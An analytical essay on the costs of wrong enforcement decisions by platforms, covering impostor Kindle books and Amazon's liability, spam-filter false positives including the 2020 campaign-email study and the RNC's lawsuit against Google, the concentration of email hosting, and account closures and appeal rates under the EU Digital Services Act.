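Amazon can lose future business when customers feel cheated. Its share of a $2.99 e-book is about 90 cents. If a typical customer brings in $20 of future profit, Amazon loses money on these sales once more than 4.5% of the deceived buyers leave for good. The $20 is a guess, but few people are likely to leave the largest bookshop over a $3 mistake, and buyers who never discover the deception have no reason to.

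Amazon presents its interests as the same as authors'. It says its rules on payment providers help it offer "a trustworthy publishing experience", and it has sued some impostors. Amazon's *Protecting authors against an international publishing scam* describes a case against nearly 20 people and their companies, who posed as Amazon Publishing and KDP. Authors paid them to publish a book and received poor service or none. In February 2025 a federal court in California awarded Amazon $36.4 million.

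The court ruled by default, which usually means the defendants never answered the claim, so Amazon may collect little of the money. Like Microsoft, Amazon was defending its own name, and it was much slower to defend Jane Friedman's.

### What liability would change

Under American law, Amazon has little reason to fear a lawsuit from someone in Friedman's position. Websites are generally not liable for what other people publish on them, and courts have been reluctant to treat a self-publishing service as a publisher. In 2016 a federal court in Ohio dismissed claims against Amazon by a couple whose engagement photo was used without their permission on the cover of a self-published erotic novel, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year.

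Under copyright law, by contrast, a site keeps its legal protection only if it removes material in response to complaints. Sarah Kendzior could file such a complaint against the near-copy of her book, but Friedman had no equivalent procedure because the fakes copied only her name.

A law could extend the procedure to names by making a shop liable if it kept selling an impostor's book after a credible complaint. The Visa complaints suggest this would work quickly, since banks that faced fines closed accounts within weeks. But the banks had little reason to keep a merchant who might be innocent, and a bookshop would likewise have little reason to keep a disputed book.

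Suppose an honest book brings the shop $50 in future income, and leaving an impostor's book on sale costs it $1,000 in damages. Removing a book pays whenever the chance that it is an impostor's exceeds

50 ÷ (50 + 1,000) = 4.8%

The shop would therefore remove books that were very probably honest. If it also had to pay $500 to every author whose book it wrongly removed, the threshold would rise to

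550 ÷ (550 + 1,000) = 35%

Liability for wrongful removal protects honest authors, but it also gives the shop a reason to leave more of the doubtful books on sale while its staff investigate.

A smaller reform would require refunds rather than damages. A shop that removed a book for impersonation would have to refund every buyer the full price, including the shop's own share. It would then earn nothing from the sales, and most buyers would not have to notice the deception to get their money back, because the shop already knows who they are.

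## Wrongly blocked senders and the concentration of filtering

Compensation for wrongful removal depends on somebody noticing the mistake. An author can see that a book has been removed from the shop, but when a filter blocks an email, the sender and the recipient may never find out.

### Where blocked mail goes

A mail provider can do three things with a message it distrusts.

| What the provider does | Can the recipient find the message? | Does the sender find out? |
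|---|---|---|
| Puts it in the spam folder | Yes, for a while | No |
| Refuses it | No | Usually, from an error message |
| Accepts it and deletes it | No | No |

Putting a legitimate message in the spam folder usually does the least harm, because a recipient waiting for a receipt or a password reset can look there. If the provider refuses the message, the sender at least gets a warning and can telephone instead. Gmail, for example, returns a code and a reason. If the provider silently deletes the message, neither the sender nor the recipient gets any notice.

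Suppose that wrongly blocking a message does *F* times as much harm as letting a spam message through. A filter should then block a message only if the probability that it is spam is above

*F* ÷ (*F* + 1)

*"In vivo" spam filtering*, a 2004 paper, describes an early filter that acted only when the probability of spam was above 99.9%, which makes sense if *F* is 999. The paper's reason is that deletion can destroy an important message without a trace. If the message goes to a folder where the recipient will find it, *F* might be only 9, and a 90% threshold is enough. But Taylor and colleagues at Google admitted that many users rarely look in the spam folder. If one recipient in ten looks, the average harm of misfiling a legitimate message is about 900 times that of letting a spam message through, and the threshold returns to 99.9%.

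Nobody publishes a reliable rate for lost legitimate mail. For years, Validity's benchmarks have shown around one in six marketing emails missing the inbox, even though the recipients signed up for them. But Validity sells help with delivery, and some subscribers no longer want the emails. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* cites a 2024 survey in which 48% of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam, though some of their mail probably belonged there.

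The same article describes OutVoice, a company with four employees whose emails went to spam, some of them with phishing warnings attached. As far as the company knew, its only remedy was to fill in a Google form. A large company can pay a consultant to find the fault. Google also used to show senders of every size graphs of their domain's reputation, but *Goodbye reputation charts* (Gurley, 2025) reports that Google retired the graphs on 30 September 2025. Senders can still see their complaint rate and delivery errors.

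### Campaign email in 2020

The most detailed public measurement of requested mail landing in spam folders is a study of American campaign emails. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University opened 102 new email accounts, split equally among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed the accounts to the mailing lists of 236 candidates for president, Senate and House, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020.

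In accounts that nobody touched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican candidates' mail to spam and 8.2% of Democrats'. Outlook sent 95.8% of Democrats' mail to spam and 75.4% of Republicans'. Yahoo's figure for Democrats was 14.2 percentage points higher than for Republicans. Later reports often misstate the Gmail result. EmailTooltester, a site that reviews email software, says a Republican email was 59.3% more likely to end up in spam. The gap was 59 percentage points, and a Republican email was about eight times as likely to end up there.

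The two parties might write different emails, so the researchers paired each message with a similar one from the other party. In one comparison they matched emails on length, readability, capital letters and number of links, and in others they matched them on the vocabulary of particular topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not match the senders' reputations. Over 80% of each party's mail came through four marketing companies, and the researchers reasoned that no filter would penalize servers that large. But Gmail also scores the domain in the "From" line, using complaints from all its users. If Republican campaigns had mailed more people who never signed up, their domains would have earned worse scores. Matching the text of the emails would not reveal this, and outsiders can't see the scores. For both parties,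 Gmail also sent a larger share of mail to spam in weeks when the party sent more.

The researchers then tested whether a user could change the outcome, using four accounts at each service for each kind of behaviour. Opening every message made almost no difference, but moving messages between folders changed Gmail's filtering a great deal.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam |
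|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| After moving all inbox mail to spam, five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| After moving all spam to the inbox, five times | 0% | 5.3% |

A Republican supporter who moved these messages out of the spam folder would therefore soon have received nearly all of them in the inbox, but an undecided voter who never opened the folder would not. Outlook's filtering barely changed when users moved messages out of spam. Iqbal and colleagues had no reason to think any company had set out to influence voters, and suggested the filters might have learned from people who marked campaign mail as spam. Goldman (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* that the researchers publicly criticized the Republicans' reading of their study.

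### The Republican lawsuit

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent the RNC's emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. In January 2023, the Federal Election Commission dismissed a related complaint that Google had in effect helped Democrats.

The trial judge dismissed the lawsuit that August but called it a "close case", according to GigaLaw's *Judge Dismisses Republican National Committee's Spam Suit Against Google*. The committee had not given enough grounds to believe that Google acted in bad faith. The committee tried again, and the same judge dismissed the case for good in 2024, according to Engadget's *The Republican National Committee loses its legal challenge to Gmail*.

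The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. The RNC had argued that Google was a common carrier, a business that offers to carry anyone's messages, like a telephone company. The judges replied that filtering is a service Google provides to its users, and that the RNC was not a user. They also thought that making Google liable for senders' losses could discourage useful spam filtering. The RNC had pointed out that the diversions stopped once it sued, and the court took this as a reason not to order Google to stop them.

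No court decided whether Gmail had treated Republicans unfairly, because at this stage judges ask only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true. The ruling isn't a precedent, but by its reasoning, a sender whose mail Gmail blocks has hardly any claim against Google. Such a sender also has no contract with the company.

### Donation links and a blocklist

The dispute revived in the summer of 2025, when the New York Post reported that Gmail was marking emails with links to WinRed, the Republicans' donation site, as dangerous while letting through links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. On 28 August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the head of Google's parent company. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), he warned that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive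 practice and might lead to an investigation. The letter relied on press reports and complaints, including one from the Republican campaign committees for the House and Senate, and contained no measurements by the agency.

Google replied that its filters "apply equally" to all senders regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*. Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson’s Ridiculous Crusade* argues that the FTC has no authority over political bias in a private company's filtering and that the First Amendment protects Google's choices.

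There was a plausible technical explanation. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that emails with WinRed links hit spam traps at about four times the rate of emails with ActBlue links in late July, as the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* concedes. Trap hits are a standard reason to blocklist a sender. emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* describes how SURBL, a Dutch-run blocklist of domains found in spam, became central to the dispute. Google stopped using a blocklist, apparently SURBL, on 15 September.

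The academics Cameron Ellis at Iowa and Lars Powell at Alabama estimated that spam filters cost Republican fundraisers 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million, according to Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. From February to April 2025, first-time donations through WinRed were 83% below normal among Outlook users alone. From 30 June to 15 September, they were 75% below normal among users of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo.

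That is $823 for each missing donation, which is very high for a first gift in response to an email. The estimate presumably includes what those donors would have given later, in which case it depends heavily on assumptions about their loyalty. Some of them may also have given by another route. The simultaneous drop at three competing companies is more informative, because it suggests a common cause, such as a blocklist or the senders' own behaviour, more than politics at Google.

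In March 2026 a group called Inbox.GOP published a test in which its accounts opened and clicked on both parties' mail equally. The conservative site Townhall (2026) suggested that the results refuted Google. But Gmail also uses other people's complaints, which a test cannot hold equal.

### A way round the filter for campaigns

From 8 September 2026, verified campaigns, parties and political committees can bypass Gmail's spam filter and deliver to inboxes as long as users report no more than 0.3% of their mail as spam over 14 days. Senders must register with an election authority and pass identity and background checks by the non-profit Campaign Verify (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Each campaign domain gets one verified address. Google ended a similar pilot in early 2023.

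Republican consultants welcomed the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected it to bring campaigns millions more dollars before the midterm elections and put many more appeals in people's inboxes. A campaign that sends a million emails a day can draw almost 3,000 complaints a day and stay in the program.

The identity checks are sensible and resemble the verified-name scheme for authors described earlier. But Google offered this route to the senders with the most influence over its regulators. According to *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026), an article from a company that sells campaign software, non-profit organizations cannot join. A charity or a four-person company with the same problem still has to rely on the ordinary filter.

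### Slogans removed as spam

The spam rules that social networks apply to posts can also catch lawful political speech. For its December 2023 report *Meta's Broken Promises*, Human Rights Watch examined 1,050 cases from that October and November in which Instagram or Facebook had removed or restricted content about Israel and Palestine. It classed 1,049 of them as peaceful support for Palestine. The platforms had repeatedly removed comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" as spam.

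Thousands of accounts posting the same few words could be a network of bots or a protest. A platform cannot tell which from the text and timing, though each account's history might show it. Calling a slogan spam also lets a platform remove it without deciding whether it breaks any rule about politics or violence.

Human Rights Watch had asked people to send in examples, so its collection shows the kinds of mistakes that occurred but gives little indication of how common they were. Meta denied deliberately suppressing any viewpoint and said that 1,000 examples were a tiny part of what people posted about the war. In more than 300 of the cases, users could not appeal because the appeal tool did not work.

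### Why fewer domains run their own mail

Wrongly blocking a sender does more damage when the company doing it handles a large share of the mail. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that accept email ran their own mail server. By 18 July 2026 only 22.4% did, and Berezin found that the figure had dropped by half a percentage point in the previous month. Google (21.8%) and Microsoft (16.8%) now receive the mail of 38.6% of these domains. The next largest company Berezin could identify, Proofpoint, receives the mail of 1.9%.

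These figures are approximate. The 2016 data came from a different list of popular sites, and some companies use a commercial service under their own server name, which makes them look independent. The figures also count domains, so a small firm has the same weight as a large one, and they leave out personal Gmail accounts. The trend still seems real. Jukka Ruohonen, who commented on Berezin's article, had found that about 24% of popular domains used Google or Microsoft in November 2019, on a slightly looser definition.

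Filtering favours large providers, partly because they receive more spam reports. Suppose a spammer writes to one mailbox in 1,000 and one recipient in 1,000 reports it. A provider with a billion mailboxes receives a million copies and 1,000 reports. A provider with 1,000 mailboxes receives one copy and almost certainly no report. The small provider can subscribe to a blocklist or buy filtering from a larger company, but then another organisation decides which mail it accepts.

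Large senders also get more trust. A provider could never refuse all mail from gmail.com, but it can refuse everything from an unfamiliar server with little harm to its users. A server that sends Gmail ten messages a day cannot build up much of a record, and a single complaint in two weeks would give it a complaint rate of 0.7%, more than twice the limit for bulk senders.

*After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) describes giving up on running a personal mail server. The server passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, had a perfect score on a public testing site and had used the same address for ten years without sending spam, but large providers still blocked its mail or made it disappear. Fenollosa blames blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses, so that one customer of a hosting company is blocked because of mail another customer sent. A reader of Berezin's article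 who runs servers for family members reports similar trouble, with Google usually putting their mail in spam and Microsoft telling them they are on a blocklist when they write to Hotmail. Berezin replied that Microsoft's private list is usually to blame and that requests through its removal form sometimes go unanswered.

Fenollosa proposes bans that start at ten minutes and lengthen with each offence, and a daily notice to the operator of any server whose mail a provider deletes. The notice would take little effort. The short first ban is riskier, because a spammer with 1,000 rented addresses could use each one again after ten minutes. A short first ban would work better for addresses with a long clean record, which spammers would have to steal or buy.

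Price and convenience probably explain more of the decline than blocked mail does. If a subscription costs $7 a month per person, a ten-person firm pays $840 a year, the same as 14 hours of a technician's time at $60 an hour. The firm also gets calendars and shared documents, and the provider fixes security holes. In 2021 attackers broke into tens of thousands of organizations through flaws in Microsoft's mail server software, which gave firms that ran their own servers a good reason to stop. Berezin notes that DNS services and content delivery have also become concentrated, and spam filters play no part in those markets.

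Berezin's figures also describe who receives a domain's mail, whereas filters affect its ability to send. A firm can keep its own server for incoming mail and pay a service to send its newsletters. Filtering was probably one of several reasons for companies to move, but it was the main reason for hobbyists such as Fenollosa.

When filtering is concentrated, one mistake can also cut a sender off from more of its readers. If 100 independent providers each wrongly block 1% of senders, a blocked sender loses about 1% of its readers. If one provider with 40% of the readers blocks the same sender, the sender loses 40% of its readers in a day. Similarly, in the WinRed episode, a problem with one set of links cut donations from users of three large services at the same time.

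### Closed Kindle accounts

Authors have a contract with Amazon, so in theory they are better off than the RNC, but they have much more to lose. When Amazon closes a KDP account, it removes all of the author's books at once. Authors in KDP Select, whose e-books are exclusive to Amazon, lose all their e-book income.

Lesley Hensell, who co-founded a consulting firm that helps sellers and authors recover Amazon accounts, told Umstattd in an interview that one common cause of suspension is a false infringement claim by a copier. The copier posts a copy or a shortened version of an author's book, builds up sales, and then reports the real author. Amazon may accept the claim because the copy has a sales history. A language model can produce the shortened version in minutes. Umstattd adds that rivals can also send fake page reads to an author's books so that Amazon's fraud detection closes the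 account, and that the closure notice often gives no understandable reason.

Umstattd recommends registering the copyright, because Amazon's staff can check a dated certificate. This is good advice, but the United States Copyright Office doesn't investigate who wrote a book, so a copier could register first if the author publishes before registering. Earlier files, drafts or emails to an editor would then be better evidence.

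When a copy is sold as a summary or commentary, Hensell advises authors to tell Amazon that it is "causing confusion for buyers", because Amazon cares more about misled customers than about copyright. That may work, but an author shouldn't need a consultant to learn which words to use.

This evidence all comes from case reports, and nobody outside Amazon knows the rate of wrongful account closures. Umstattd says that innocent authors lose their accounts every day, and more often than before, but gives no count. Hensell has helped thousands of clients, but they include sellers of ordinary goods, some of whom may have broken the rules, and the firm earns money from worried authors. If Amazon had a million active publishers and wrongly closed one account in 1,000 each year, 1,000 publishers a year would lose their accounts. Forums and podcasts would have plenty of stories at that rate or at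 one ten times higher.

### Softening a wrong closure

Much of the harm comes from closing the account before investigating. A shop could instead freeze new uploads and royalty payments while leaving the existing books on sale. For an author who earns $30,000 a year, a mistaken month-long freeze delays $2,500, while a mistaken closure of the same length loses that money and damages the books' sales rank. A freeze does warn dishonest publishers, but they gain little from the warning because Amazon still holds their recent royalties. If a book is published under a stolen name, every further sale deceives another buyer, but the shop can withdraw that title alone.

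A useful reason for a block identifies the book and the rule. Given a reason such as "Chapters 3 to 9 of this title match an earlier book by another publisher", an innocent author can answer with evidence, and a copier learns nothing new. Platforms have more reason to keep secret the signals that link accounts, but they could still say that they suspect a second account and ask the author to explain, which a couple sharing a bank account could easily do.

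Human review matters most for decisions that end someone's livelihood. A shop that received 1,000 appeals a month and spent an hour on each would need about six full-time reviewers, far fewer than it would need to check every upload.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, requires several of these safeguards:

- A platform must give a specific reason when it removes content, suspends an account or stops payments.
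- Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint.
- They can then go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays the body's fee, and the user pays little or nothing.
- Before suspending users who often post plainly illegal content, a platform must warn them. It must also stop handling notices from people who frequently send baseless ones, which would include a copier who made false claims repeatedly.

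The dispute bodies cannot force a platform to obey their decisions, and very small platforms are exempt from the complaint rules. The rules protect only users in the EU, so they would not help an American novelist. KDP stores and displays material that publishers upload, so the act ought to cover it, though Amazon could argue that it sells the books as a retailer. The act does not treat email as an online platform, so the complaint and dispute rules do not apply to it, and neither Fenollosa nor OutVoice could use them.

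In the United States, authors accused of copyright infringement can send a counter-notice. The site may then restore the book after 10 to 14 working days unless the accuser sues. This process addresses a false claim against one book, but it does not oblige Amazon to reopen an account.

### How often appeals succeed

No figures exist for KDP, but other platforms' results suggest that many people who appeal are right. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies overturned 52% of the decisions they reviewed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, decided more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so cases in the user's favour. That share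 includes cases the platform lost by default because it did not hand over the disputed post.

YouTube's figures come closest to measuring false infringement claims. Its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with material that rights holders have registered. In the first half of 2021, it made about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of the disputes. At least 2.2 million claims, or 0.3% of the total, were therefore wrong or not worth defending. The true figure is higher if some uploaders with a good case didn't dispute the claim.

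The share of appeals that succeed can differ greatly from a platform's error rate. Suppose a shop closes 1,000 accounts and is wrong about 50 of them. All 50 honest publishers and 100 dishonest ones appeal. If reviewers reinstate 40 of the honest publishers and five of the dishonest ones, 30% of appeals succeed, although only 5% of the closures were mistakes. A low success rate can be just as misleading if the appeal form is hard to find or reviewers merely repeat the first decision.

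Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of closures, including those that nobody appealed. If outside reviewers examined 400 and found 20 mistakes, the estimated rate would be 5%, give or take about two percentage points. At an hour per case, the review would take one person about ten weeks. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation but lets them choose the method, so the published figures are hard to compare.
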